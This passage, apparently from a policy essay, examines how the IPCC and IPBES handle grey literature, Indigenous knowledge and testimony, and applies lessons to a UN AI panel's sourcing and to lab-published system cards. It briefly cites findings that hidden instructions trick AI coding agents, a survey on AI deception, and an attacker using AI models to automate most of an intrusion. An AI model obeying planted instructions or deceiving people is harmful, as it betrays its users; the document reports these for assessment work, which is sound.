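| Rain-fed harvests in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020 | A 2003 policy paper on Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia | Badly sourced and too broad; the Moroccan estimate behind it concerned dry years |
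| Up to 40% of the Amazon forest could react drastically to slightly less rain | A 2000 report on forest fires by WWF and IUCN | Badly sourced, but defensible |
| 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level | Figures from a Dutch government agency | Wrong; 26% lies below sea level and another 29% is prone to river flooding |

The Amazon claim came from research by the ecologist Daniel Nepstad, who said that the IPCC was right and that the WWF report had merely cited his work incompletely. The *Sunday Times*, which had attacked the claim, withdrew its article in June 2010. Repetition was more of a problem for the African claim, which the IPCC carried into the summary of its final synthesis. The summary referred to "some countries", so a government reading it could not tell that the worst figure applied to drought years in one country.

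An assessor who went only by the type of publisher would have misjudged these cases. WWF reports were the source for one claim that was badly wrong and one that was roughly right, and the Dutch error came from the official body that should have known best.

### What the errors cost

The Dutch parliament and environment minister wanted to know whether the rest of the report was sound. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, checked 32 summary statements about regional impacts and published its audit in July 2010. It found no error that undermined the main conclusions, but it did find another significant mistake. The report gave a 50 to 60% fall in the productivity of anchovy fisheries off West Africa, when the figure in its source described extreme winds and turbulence at sea. PBL also criticised the summaries for concentrating on harmful impacts without explaining that choice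 to readers. The agency had some stake in the outcome, since it had supplied the faulty sea-level figure, for which it accepted responsibility. But it published its reasoning for each statement, so others could check the audit.

The UN and the IPCC meanwhile asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton, reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall. But it found few cases where authors had marked grey literature as unpublished or unreviewed, which the IPCC's rules required. The committee recommended more specific guidance on judging such sources, a list of unacceptable ones, and proper marking.

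The errors' effect on public trust is harder to measure because another scandal came first. In November 2009 somebody published thousands of emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating data and suppressing dissent. Unlike the glacier affair, which concerned a citation, "Climategate" concerned the scientists' conduct, and later inquiries largely cleared them.

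Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who believed global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% around New Year 2010. Trust in scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from a little over 80% to 74%. The interviews had ended by 3 January, more than two weeks before the IPCC withdrew the glacier date, although people often attribute these declines to both scandals. By that June, when the glacier story was widely known, belief had recovered slightly to 61%. In Britain, the share who thought the climate was changing fell from 83% in November 2009 to 75% in February 2010, a period that included both scandals, a failed climate summit in Copenhagen and a very cold winter.

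Jon Krosnick of Stanford University came closest to separating the effects of the two affairs, in a June 2010 survey that asked Americans about each. Nine per cent knew of the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists shouldn't be trusted, and 13% drew that conclusion from the reported flaws in the IPCC's work. He found no general decline in trust. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so these answers don't settle the matter. Still, the glacier error probably did the IPCC little harm with the general public. The harm to the institution is clearer, because the error led to months of official scrutiny and gave opponents an example they could use to challenge the IPCC's credibility.

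### The rule the IPCC adopted

In the decisions it took at Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures, including the annex on literature. Its main clauses are these:

1. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists.
2. They may use reports from governments, industry, research institutions and other organisations, as well as conference proceedings, but take on extra responsibility for the quality of such sources.
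3. Newspapers and magazines are, in general, not valid sources of scientific information.
4. Blogs, social networking sites and broadcast media are not acceptable.
5. Personal communications of scientific results, such as an unpublished figure in an email, are not acceptable either.
6. Each chapter team reviews the quality and validity of every source before using it, and the coordinating lead authors ensure that the team follows the procedure.
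7. If the public can't obtain a source, the author sends a copy to the working group's support staff. The group's co-chairs provide it to reviewers on request, and the IPCC secretariat keeps it after publication.
8. Review editors, who oversee the handling of comments on a draft, help authors apply all this consistently.

These clauses would have kept *New Scientist* out of the Asia chapter, but the chapter cited WWF instead, which the second clause still permits. Only the sixth would have prevented that citation, and it was hardly new. The procedures of the IPCC (2003) already included an annex that required chapter teams to review the quality of each source that was unpublished or not peer reviewed, so the glacier authors broke an existing rule. An IPCC task group recognised part of this in 2010, when it argued that briefings at authors' meetings and guidance notes were the most effective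 way to help.

The IPCC did not adopt all of the InterAcademy Council's proposals. Under the new annex, reviewed and unreviewed sources go into a single reference list, and authors no longer have to label the unpublished ones. The label was crude, since it would have grouped a national statistics office with a pressure group, but without it readers can't quickly tell which findings depend on work that no journal examined. When critics raised the subject again in 2012, the panel issued a statement defending "appropriate use" of such literature, according to IISD, a Canadian policy institute.

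### What the rule would do to an AI assessment

Neither AI body requires peer review. The first AI Safety Report selected sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they described their methods, limitations and opposing views, according to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Openness is a good test, but originality and impact are weaker guides to accuracy, since the 2035 date had a good deal of impact. Bommasani contrasts this reliance on expert judgement with public health, where assessors grade evidence on a common scale called GRADE. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states no rule for sources in its Preliminary Report. About 40 of its 386 references are preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review, and many others are web pages, working papers and company announcements.

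The table applies the IPCC's rule to some of the Panel's findings and the sources the Panel cites for them. A finding that fails the rule might still be true, and the Panel might find another source for it.

| Finding in the Preliminary Report | Source cited | Under the IPCC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress may be speeding up | A blog post by the research group Epoch AI; a web page by METR, which tests AI agents | The blog post falls; the web page could stay as an institute's report |
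| Frontier models found many unknown software flaws within weeks | An announcement by Anthropic, a frontier lab; a blog post by Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser | The blog post falls; the announcement is a borderline case |
| AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code | A blog post by Google's chief executive | Falls |
| ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months | A Reuters news story | Falls in most readings |
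| Hidden instructions can trick AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | A preprint | Stays, after a check |
| Young Americans in exposed jobs saw a relative fall in employment of about 15% | A university working paper | Stays, after a check |
| An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes | A UNICEF brief | Stays, after a check |

An assessor who insisted on peer review would have to drop all seven, given the sources the Panel cites, including the two on workers and children, which don't rely on the labs. The AI Safety Report would also lose evidence. It bases its finding that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks partly on security analyses by AI companies, and its account of biological weapons safeguards on the companies' tests before release. Companies usually publish such tests in a system card, a document that accompanies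 a new model. The IPCC's rule would probably admit a system card as an industry report and leave the authors to decide how far to trust a firm with an interest in the result.

Some findings would remain even if the Panel accepted only peer-reviewed papers. It takes its figures on how well chatbots persuade voters from *Science* and *Nature*, and its account of AI deception from a survey in the journal *Patterns*. The oldest of these is from 2024. A panel restricted to such papers would know less about what this year's models can do than about the effects of last year's.

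The ban on blogs makes even less sense here than it did for climate. AI research groups often put their data and methods in a blog post because it is quick, and such a post can be easier to check than a journal article published without its data. The ban would also exclude criticism and the evidence offered for it. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal security blog, criticizes the Panel's box on cyber capabilities for relying on Anthropic and one of its partners. It adds that another company, AISLE, had reproduced Anthropic's showcase discoveries with eight openly available models in April 2026, and that the Panel never mentioned this.

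The post needs checking too. It lists the box's references as numbers 16, 17 and 72, but the box cites 17, 72 and 229. Number 229 is an update to the AI Safety Report, and the Panel uses number 16 elsewhere. The complaint still mostly holds, because the Panel cites number 229 only for a point about physical threats such as biological weapons. Three of the box's most striking examples, flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, have no reference beside them. But flyingpenguin goes too far in treating AISLE's results as disproof. Showing that cheaper models can also find a flaw undermines a claim that only a frontier model could, but it doesn't show that the frontier model failed to find it.

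The blog proposes that no claim about a model's abilities should enter a UN assessment on the maker's word alone. Applied as a ban, this rule would exclude findings that nobody outside the company can yet test, including some warnings. If the rule instead required the assessment to tell readers when a company is the only source, it would add one clause to each such finding.

An AI assessment should change the IPCC's rule to let authors cite a blog post that gives its data and methods. It should keep the bar on personal communications, because a reader can't check an email. Entry 214 in the Panel's list, cited for the worldwide spread of AI, comes close to being a personal communication. It is an OpenAI "company communication" about a funding round, with a date but no title or web address. Somebody also has to do the checking that the rule's sixth clause requires, because the glacier authors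 showed that it can't be left to good intentions.

### A source check in four steps

The following routine would suit any source, peer reviewed or not, but authors short of time should start with grey literature and every finding in the summary.

1. Find the origin. The author follows the citations back to whoever measured, counted or witnessed the thing, and cites that source.
2. Archive it. The author saves a dated copy where the other authors and the reviewers can open it.
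3. Name who vouches for it. A short note records who produced the figure, by what method, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone else has confirmed it.
4. Have a second author verify it. Someone who didn't write the sentence opens the saved copy, marks the passage, and confirms that it supports every part of the sentence, including the place, the date and the group of people concerned.

The first step would have exposed the glacier date, because the citations led to a magazine and then to a working group's report that didn't contain the date. It also prevents double counting. The Panel lists the study of Tigrinya medical translation three times, as numbers 74, 341 and 350, so a reader who counts references will overestimate the number of studies. The Panel also cites the AI Safety Report for facts that other people established, such as AI systems' gold-medal results at the 2025 International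 Mathematical Olympiad. The Panel would do better to cite the competition or the developers, for the same reason that the IPCC should not have cited WWF.

Archiving matters more for AI than it did for climate, because Epoch AI and METR update their web pages as new models appear. In 2027, a reader who follows the Panel's reference to a benchmark page may find different numbers and be unable to tell whether the Panel made a mistake. Quickly checking the web addresses can also catch errors. The Panel gives the same address for references 345 and 346, which have different authors and titles, so at least one entry is wrong.

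The third step would have changed the sentence about computer code. The Panel writes of "AI developers" in general, but the 75% figure comes from a single company's chief executive, in a post promoting that company's cloud business.

The fourth step takes the most time and is the hardest to replace, because most citation errors occur when a sentence misstates a sound source. The Panel writes in its third chapter that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In its executive summary, it omits the United States, changes "roughly" to "over" and changes 1940 to 1945. The Panel also reports that laboratories produced data more than ten times as fast, but in the summary it describes this as a more than tenfold increase in the speed of discovering materials. A laboratory can produce a great deal of data without finding anything useful. In the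 cyber box, the Panel describes a rise in Firefox security fixes from 20 or 30 a month to 423 as a 1,000% surge, but the increase is between about 1,300% and 2,000%.

None of these errors overturns a major conclusion, and the last one understates the case made by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. But the summary gives no reference numbers, and the Panel offers it in all six official UN languages while offering the full report only in English and French. An official who works in Arabic or Chinese sees the altered version and can't easily check the original.

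The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, dismisses the Preliminary Report as "a citation collage" and points to its 386 references, assembled in three months. A long reference list is not a fault in an assessment. The speed is a fairer concern, though checking the references need not have taken long. If each takes half an hour, which is a guess, all 386 would take 193 hours, or about five hours for each of the 40 members. If that is too much, a second author can check a random sample. If 60 randomly chosen references contain no faults, the authors could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of all the references are faulty.

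### One sentence about AI in schools

The Panel reports gains in education from AI tools that put people first, followed sound teaching principles and were used by well-prepared teachers. It gives one reference for this, number 84.

The first three steps raise no problems. Number 84 is *Technology and Child Development* (2017), an original study by the economist Julian Cristia and colleagues, published in a respected peer-reviewed journal. The researchers evaluated One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave simple computers to schoolchildren, in 318 primary schools in rural Peru. The laptops went to randomly chosen schools, so the comparison is strong.

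It fails at the fourth step because the referenced study is about laptops, not AI tools, and mostly did not find the gains in question. After 15 months, the number of computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18 and the children used them much more, but the researchers found no evidence of any effect on test scores in mathematics or language. They found some signs of better general cognitive skills but considered them inconclusive.

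Later work makes the citation look worse. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024) followed a larger group of 531 schools through 2019 and found negative effects on completing primary and secondary education. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a research brief on that follow-up, Cueto, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues suggest that future research examine whether advances in AI could support more personalised teaching. Cristia, who co-wrote the study that the Panel cites for gains from AI tools, therefore regards the value of such tools as still to be investigated.

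The Panel may have meant to cite the Peruvian study as a warning that hardware achieves little unless teachers know how to use it. That would fit the surrounding passage well, and would mean that somebody attached the reference to the wrong sentence. The entry also has stray asterisks around the journal's name, which nearby entries do not. Some software, including chatbots and ordinary note-taking programs, uses asterisks to mark italics. The asterisks therefore suggest that somebody pasted the entry in without tidying it, but they don't show where it came from.

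The sentence could still be true despite the mismatch. Elsewhere the Panel describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. In practice sessions, pupils with an AI tutor designed to give guided hints did 127% better than pupils without AI, while those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better. When the researchers later tested them without help, the chatbot group did worse than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group largely avoided this harm. The experiment supports the part of the sentence about careful design, but only for practice sessions, and it isn't evidence of lasting gains or of the value of well-prepared teachers. A second author could have replaced the sentence with one about the Türkiye experiment, and moved the Peruvian study to a sentence about what happens when schools receive technology and little else.

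The IPCC's rule on grey literature would not have caught any of this, because number 84 is the kind of source the rule prioritizes.

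## Including Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge

Reviewers can check a source only if it is written down, but many people who know a place or a job well have never written down what they know. Indigenous and local knowledge is what communities learn from living somewhere for a long time, and they often pass it on by word of mouth. Practitioner knowledge is what people learn from doing a job. IPBES has worked on using Indigenous and local knowledge since governments founded it. The IPCC took up the subject later and has no formal definition of practitioner knowledge.

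### The IPBES procedure

Governments adopted the basic framework in Bonn in March 2017. IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017) has four phases: agreeing on the questions with communities, gathering the evidence, asking communities to review the drafts, and taking the results back to them. Peter Bates, who works in the IPBES support unit for this knowledge at UNESCO, described the current practice at an IPCC workshop in February 2026. According to slides that the IPCC (2026) published, it works roughly as follows:

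1. **Scoping.** Before an assessment starts, IPBES holds an online workshop with members of communities. Authors later develop questions about Indigenous and local knowledge for each chapter.
2. **Liaison authors.** The authors who work on this knowledge in different chapters form a liaison group. It meets regularly with a standing task force, 10 of whose 14 members are Indigenous.
3. **Open call.** IPBES invites contributions online. Authors also search the literature and other material, including community reports, videos, art and poetry.
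4. **Dialogue workshops.** Authors and community members meet three times during a full-length assessment: to discuss its main ideas, to go through the first drafts, and to go through the second drafts and the summary for policymakers.
5. **Consent.** IPBES seeks free, prior and informed consent, which means that people agree without pressure, before anyone uses their knowledge, and after learning what IPBES wants it for. They can also ask IPBES to keep information confidential.
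6. **Return.** When the assessment is finished, IPBES produces fact sheets and webinars for communities.

IPBES publishes a report of each dialogue workshop, and the assessment cites that report, so readers can look up an elder's spoken account. Participants can then check at the next workshop whether the authors have understood them. IPBES's *Report of the first Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (2025), from its assessment of biodiversity monitoring, also includes the consent document, so readers can see the terms on which people spoke.

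Under its 2017 framework, IPBES asks its authors to use knowledge that somebody has already recorded in a form others can consult, rather than sending them out to do fieldwork. Where no such record exists, IPBES encourages partner organisations to create one, for instance by holding local workshops. A community that nobody has visited may still be missing from the assessment.

IPBES added most of these steps gradually. The table uses a count from *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES* (Athayde, Cariño and colleagues, 2023) and includes only workshops of at least a day that IPBES organised for the assessment in question.

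| Assessment | Completed | Liaison group | Dialogue workshops | Open call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollination | 2016 | No | 1 | No |
| Four regional assessments | 2018 | No | 1 or 2 each | No |
| Land degradation | 2018 | No | None | No |
| Global Assessment | 2019 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Sustainable use of wild species | 2022 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Values of nature | 2022 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

The pollination assessment, which Future Earth praised for including Indigenous knowledge, did so with a single workshop and without an open call.

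### What the Global Assessment gained

The 2019 Global Assessment was the first at world scale to work with this knowledge systematically, according to a 2020 article by Pam McElwee of Rutgers University and other assessment authors. Its summary for policymakers reported that Indigenous peoples traditionally own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land, and that nature is generally declining more slowly there than elsewhere. It also reported that nature was deteriorating according to 72% of local indicators, which are signs that communities themselves watch, such as how plentiful a certain fish is.

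The last figure adds information that satellites and species counts don't provide, because the communities chose what to watch. But it is a share of indicators, not of places or species, and the indicators weren't a random sample. Researchers may have gone more often to places where something was going wrong. The figure is therefore good evidence that many communities see decline, but weaker evidence of how widespread the decline is.

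Athayde and colleagues asked participants in IPBES's work what had gone wrong. They received answers from 16 members of Indigenous and local communities and from 18 authors of the Global Assessment and the two assessments completed in 2022. Both groups thought that the knowledge had improved the findings, and that the dialogue workshops worked particularly well. They also described these problems:

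- Authors from outside the communities often interpreted the knowledge through scientific frameworks, which limited what they could convey.
- Authors who worked with it had to keep justifying their methods to colleagues, which added to their workload.
- Chapters often had too few such authors to search the grey literature properly or to process everything that people sent in.
- Contributors couldn't always tell what the authors had done with their input.
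- Few community members applied to be authors, because of the dominance of English and of quantitative methods, and because few had an employer who would give them time for it.
- IPBES didn't pay for experts from the UN's Western group of countries to travel, so a Sámi reindeer herder from Norway, for example, would have had to find the money elsewhere.

The survey was small, and the people who ran it belonged to the task force and support unit whose work they were reviewing, which is a reason to discount the praise more than the complaints.

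### The cost

The procedure takes longer than reading a paper, and authors can't speed it up to meet a deadline. The 2017 framework recognises that customary institutions need time to decide, and that different groups within a community, such as elders or women, may hold different rights over the community's knowledge.

Including this knowledge also costs money. For its February 2026 workshops on knowledge and methods, the IPCC budgeted 200,000 Swiss francs to support 50 participants from developing countries and economies in transition, or 4,000 francs each for three days. At that rate, three workshops with 30 supported participants each would cost 360,000 francs, excluding translation and staff. Communities also bear part of the burden, since their members often give their time without pay.

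### Testing the knowledge or setting it beside science

Assessors can combine this knowledge with science in two ways. They can ask scientists to test its claims and keep those that pass. Or they can have the holders of each kind of knowledge, including scientists, check their own claims by their own methods, then compare the results and report where they agree and disagree. Maria Tengö of the Stockholm Resilience Centre and her colleagues proposed the second method in 2014 and called it the multiple evidence base.

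Scientists and Iñupiat hunters came to agree about the bowhead whales of northern Alaska after researchers tested the hunters' claims. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission banned the hunt because scientists believed that perhaps no more than 2,000 whales remained. The hunters said that the observers were missing whales that travelled under the ice or far from shore. Researchers then added underwater microphones and aerial surveys to their counts, and by the early 1990s their estimates had passed 7,000. Part of the increase came from population growth, but the hunters had been right about where the whales were.

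The hunters' case supports testing claims, but it also shows the risk of excluding them until scientists have tested them. In 1977 an assessor following that rule would have excluded the hunters' account for lack of data, even though the hunters had identified the fault in the scientists' data.

Scientific and local evidence can conflict, as they did over polar bears in western Hudson Bay, Canada. Scientists estimated that the population fell from about 1,200 in 1987 to about 935 in 2004. Inuit in the area reported seeing more bears, and many objected to cuts in hunting quotas. The scientists attributed the sightings to sea ice breaking up earlier, which drove hungry bears ashore and towards settlements. Later aerial surveys estimated the population at 842 in 2016 and 618 in 2021.

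If that explanation is correct, both groups accurately described what they had seen. People were meeting more bears while the total number fell. An assessor using the multiple evidence base would report both observations instead of deciding which side was right, so readers would learn both that the bears had become scarcer and that they had become more dangerous to live beside.

According to the IPCC workshop slides, people using this approach gather knowledge from diverse sources, translate it so that each side understands the other, analyse together where it agrees or conflicts, summarise it without hiding the differences, and then apply it. BES-Net (2024), a UN-backed network, recommends the same model for national ecosystem assessments. According to a study described in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026), participants also need room to contest one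 another's ideas, and somebody has to deal with differences in power between them.

The approach has two weaknesses. An outsider usually can't judge how strict a community's own checks were, and a report that two groups disagree is of limited help to a government that needs one number to set a hunting quota. Agreement can also mislead. If villagers learned of a decline from a visiting biologist, their account doesn't independently confirm the biologist's.

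Assessors should therefore gather and report the knowledge side by side, but seek a test when a decision depends on a measurable quantity or cause. They should publish the community's account while they wait for the result.

### The dispute over "nature's contributions to people"

The terms an assessment uses can also determine what communities are able to tell it. For years researchers had used the term "ecosystem services" for the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water or crop pollination. In 2018 Sandra Díaz, an Argentine ecologist who co-chaired the Global Assessment, and her colleagues argued in *Science* for a different term, "nature's contributions to people".

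Díaz and her colleagues believed that ecology and economics had dominated work on ecosystem services, leaving too little room for the social sciences and Indigenous knowledge. They made three main changes. The new term covers harm, such as disease, as well as benefits. Culture now affects every category instead of being a separate one. And assessors can report either with a general list of 18 categories or in a community's own terms, which may not divide nature into separate goods at all.

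Several leading researchers on ecosystem services were annoyed. Rudolf de Groot, Robert Costanza and others replied that ecosystem services were already nature's contributions to people. They argued that the field had long studied culture and non-monetary values, and that a new name would confuse governments that had only recently learned the old one. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, listed five reasons why the journal would have rejected the article.

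The critics were right that the literature was broader than the *Science* article suggested, though they also had a professional stake in the older term. Díaz and her colleagues had the better argument about reporting, because someone who regards a river as a relative can't easily explain its importance in a box marked "water supply".

However, the best-known result came from the general list. The Global Assessment found that 14 of the list's 18 categories had declined since 1970. Descriptions in each community's own terms were the part of the new framework most useful to Indigenous peoples, but they were also the hardest part to get into the pages that governments read, because a global summary has little room for them.

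### Decoration or a lower standard of proof

Some critics say that assessors include Indigenous knowledge only to make a scientific report look inclusive, while others say that assessors hold it to a lower standard than other evidence.

Some evidence supports the first charge. The 2017 framework refers to illustrating assessments with the "voices and faces" of Indigenous peoples, which sounds like decoration. More seriously, IPBES invited submissions that its authors didn't process systematically, and contributors couldn't see what happened to their work. But the charge doesn't fit all of IPBES's work. The local indicators in the Global Assessment are a finding rather than an illustration. For IPBES's later assessment of the links between biodiversity, water, food, health and climate, authors analysed observations and indicators from 87 case studies of Indigenous and local communities.

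The evidence for the second charge is weaker. Under the IPBES framework, authors are to use the platform's usual confidence terms when they summarise Indigenous and local knowledge. The authors who had to keep defending their methods to colleagues evidently faced more scrutiny than usual.

Many organisations have claimed that Indigenous territories contain 80% of the world's remaining biodiversity. In 2024 Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, several of them Indigenous, reported in *Nature* that the figure had no basis. It had spread much as the glacier date did, through reports that cited one another. No community had observed it, and researchers who work closely with communities exposed the error.

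The criticism that Indigenous and local knowledge is included only as decoration is therefore better supported, though much of that support comes from 34 survey responses. The lack of known errors in IPBES's findings from this knowledge would be stronger evidence if someone had audited them, as the Dutch environment agency audited the IPCC's regional claims.

### The IPCC's more cautious approach

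The IPCC has mostly admitted Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge through published work. Only published data enter its review process, according to *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact* (de Rijke, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2025). A hunter's account therefore counts once a researcher has written it up, which makes it easier to check but lets the researcher decide what to include.

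In the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, which ended in 2023, the use of Indigenous knowledge depended heavily on who was writing. The working group on impacts included it in every chapter of its report, a first for the IPCC. In the North America chapter, a team of Indigenous contributors from Canada, the United States and Mexico wrote the text on Indigenous peoples. The working groups on physical science and on cutting emissions did much less to include Indigenous knowledge. IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledge to transform IPCC assessments* (May 2026), which drew on interviews with nine IPCC and IPBES authors, concluded that this knowledge was still marginal in the IPCC's work.

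In the current seventh cycle, every working group's outline covers Indigenous knowledge, and every report has Indigenous lead authors. In February 2025 the IPCC also agreed to hold the workshop at which Bates later spoke. It took place in Reading, England, and just over half of the 43 participants had never worked with the IPCC.

In its workshop report, the IPCC (2026) acknowledges that its approach has been "less systematic" than IPBES's. The participants asked for guidance on evidence from outside academic journals, separate task groups on Indigenous and local knowledge, funding for Indigenous authors, and an outside evaluation of how the IPCC uses their contributions. The report stresses that these are recommendations, not decisions.

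Two of the recommendations need more thought. One would widen the IPCC's evidence to include "values-based" information. An assessor should report a community's values as facts about that community, but they can't settle how fast a glacier is melting. If the IPCC blurred that difference, the charge that it was accepting a lower standard of evidence would become much stronger. The other recommendation would invite Indigenous contributors to respond to reviewers' comments, approve edits to their text, or both. The right to respond protects them from distortion, but a right to approve every edit could let one group of authors block a correction, so the IPCC would need a way to publish the disagreement instead.

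Governments have moved more slowly. At their March 2026 meeting in Bangkok, Indigenous and local knowledge was among 12 topics proposed for a review of the IPCC's procedures, according to Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Brazil, Belgium, South Korea and Samoa were among those that supported discussing it, but governments couldn't agree on how to run the review and left it to future sessions. The next session, in Addis Ababa in October, was suspended in a dispute over the timetable for the seventh assessment. It resumed online in December to deal with the timetable and the budget, according to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7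 timeline talks* (2026).

The IPCC may not need to wait for them. Its legal officer told the Bangkok meeting that changes in practice or guidance could address each of the 12 topics. Such changes would be enough for authors to work more closely with communities, but whether they did would depend on each author's willingness.

### Who holds such knowledge about AI

A herder's or hunter's knowledge is so valuable because it draws on a long record of observation, built up over generations. AI has no close counterpart to that record. Few people have used the same version of a model for even two years, and a content moderator's account of a filter from 2024 may describe software that no longer exists.

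People who work with AI, or who have to live with its decisions, notice things that tests miss. A test usually examines a model, while these people see what happens when a hospital with staffing problems uses it, or when someone has to appeal its decision on a benefit office's form. Staffing problems and appeal forms often change more slowly than the software. The table gives four examples of what such people are well placed to report, and what an assessor would need other evidence to establish.

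| Witness | Can report | Needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderators | What kinds of abuse get past a filter, and what rules and quotas they work under | What share of all abuse gets through |
| Clinicians | When staff ignore or override a tool's advice, and why | Whether the tool saves or costs lives |
| Benefit claimants | What a decision letter told them, and whether they could reach a person | Why the system flagged them |
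| Speakers of neglected languages | Whether an answer is wrong, insulting or dangerous in their language | How often such answers occur |

A fluent speaker's judgement that a word in a translation means "insecticide" is direct evidence, whereas a doctor's belief that a tool reduces deaths is an opinion until someone compares outcomes. Any test of the Tigrinya translations that the UN Panel described would have to rely on such a speaker at some point. For questions of meaning, assessors should treat competent speakers' judgements as measurements, and consult several speakers because people disagree about tone and dialect.

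"Practitioner" is also a loose term that covers both the engineer who sells a hospital its diagnostic software and the nurse who has to use it. At the Reading workshop, participants recalled an IPCC author who had asserted that only engineering companies could deliver solutions to climate change. They took this as a sign that commercial interests can shape what practitioners say they know, and the workshop recommended a review of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy. If an AI assessment accepted evidence from practitioners without asking who employed them, a good deal of that evidence would come from vendors.

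### When testimony should count

An AI assessment should accept testimony as evidence on the following conditions.

1. **The witness was there.** She describes what she saw or did herself, and says when, where and with which product. If she doesn't know the version, the date will often be enough for someone else to work it out.
2. **The assessor knows how much she saw.** Someone who reviewed 400 posts a day for a year and someone who saw one bad answer can both be truthful, but their accounts support different claims.
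3. **Something independent supports the account.** This could be a document, a repeat of the test, or a witness from another workplace. Two colleagues who have talked the matter over count as little more than one.
4. **The assessor knows her interests.** These include her employer, any lawsuit and any campaign she belongs to. An interest doesn't disqualify her, any more than it disqualifies a company that reports on its own model.
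5. **She has consented and is safe.** Moderators often sign confidentiality agreements, and a claimant may fear losing her payments. The secretariat can keep a name on file, as IPBES does with confidential information, and publish only the role and the country.
6. **She has checked the passage.** She can correct the authors' account of what she said, but has no veto over their conclusions.

The fifth condition draws on IPBES, but an AI assessment shouldn't apply the whole doctrine of free, prior and informed consent to everyone. For Indigenous peoples, consent rests on collective rights that the UN has recognised, and the Indigenous participants at Reading insisted on that distinct status. A moderator can agree to speak for herself, but a community may have a say in how recordings in its Indigenous language are used, even if every speaker has signed a form.

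Even testimony that meets all six conditions can't support every kind of claim. One well-supported account can show that something happens, and sometimes how, but not how common it is. The polar bear dispute went wrong partly because people treated reports of encounters as a count of bears. An assessor could easily make the same mistake with moderators, who see only the posts that a filter or a user has sent them. Testimony is also weak evidence that something doesn't happen. If nobody has complained about a benefits system, the claimants may be content, or they may not know that software made the decision.

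The UN Panel could gather such evidence without doing new research or citing private emails. Under its power to consult outside experts, it could hold dialogue workshops, as IPBES does, then publish and cite the workshop reports. There isn't time for a full series before the report due in May 2027, but the Panel could hold one online workshop early in the year on what the draft leaves out, and another on the draft itself. Trade unions, patients' groups and language associations could nominate participants, and an open call could invite people who belong to none of them. IPBES collected more evidence than its authors could handle, so the Panel should limit the call to a few questions and ask only for evidence it will read.

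Where an account has already reached a court or an incident database, the Panel can compare it with that record. Otherwise, the Panel's wording has to make the limits of the evidence clear. If five moderators at two companies in Nairobi say that a filter regularly passes threats written in Somali, and two of them can show examples, the Panel could write, "Moderators at two companies reported in early 2027 that a filter passed threats in Somali, and examples support their account." That evidence would not support a claim that AI filters miss most threats in African languages. The Panel could add that nobody outside the companies knows how often the filter misses threats, and ask the companies for the rate.

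## Reading what the labs publish about their own systems

AI companies are also witnesses with an interest in the outcome, but they have seen things that no content moderator or nurse could. They publish four main kinds of documents about their own systems:

- **System cards** report the company's tests of a new model. Usually only the company can test a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if somebody got around them.
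- **Safety frameworks** describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, often by naming abilities that would call for extra protection. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework is good evidence of what a company promised, but only its staff know how strictly they apply it.
- **Usage studies** describe what people do with a model. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Harvard classified a large sample of messages and found that most had nothing to do with work. Nobody without access to OpenAI's logs could have done that.
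- **Threat reports** describe how criminals and spies have used a company's models. The company can see the accounts and the requests, while a victim usually sees only the attack.

Even here a company's view is partial, because it sees its own customers and nobody else's.

Sometimes a threat report is the only account of an event. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Outsiders can't recalculate that percentage without the logs. Bengio and colleagues attribute the figure to "one AI developer" in the body of their chapter on cyberattacks. But in the key points at the top of the chapter, they write that at least one real incident involved semi-autonomous attack capabilities, without mentioning that the source is a developer. Four more words there would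 have identified the source for the many officials who will read only the key points.

### An admission and an allegation

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a result that the company had some reason to dislike. It comes from an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Participants worked on stand-ins for the steps involved in acquiring a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, models without the relevant safeguards gave them substantial help compared with the internet alone. Earlier uplift studies, including one by OpenAI, had found small effects or none. In 2025, companies released some models, including Claude Opus 4, with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out such help.

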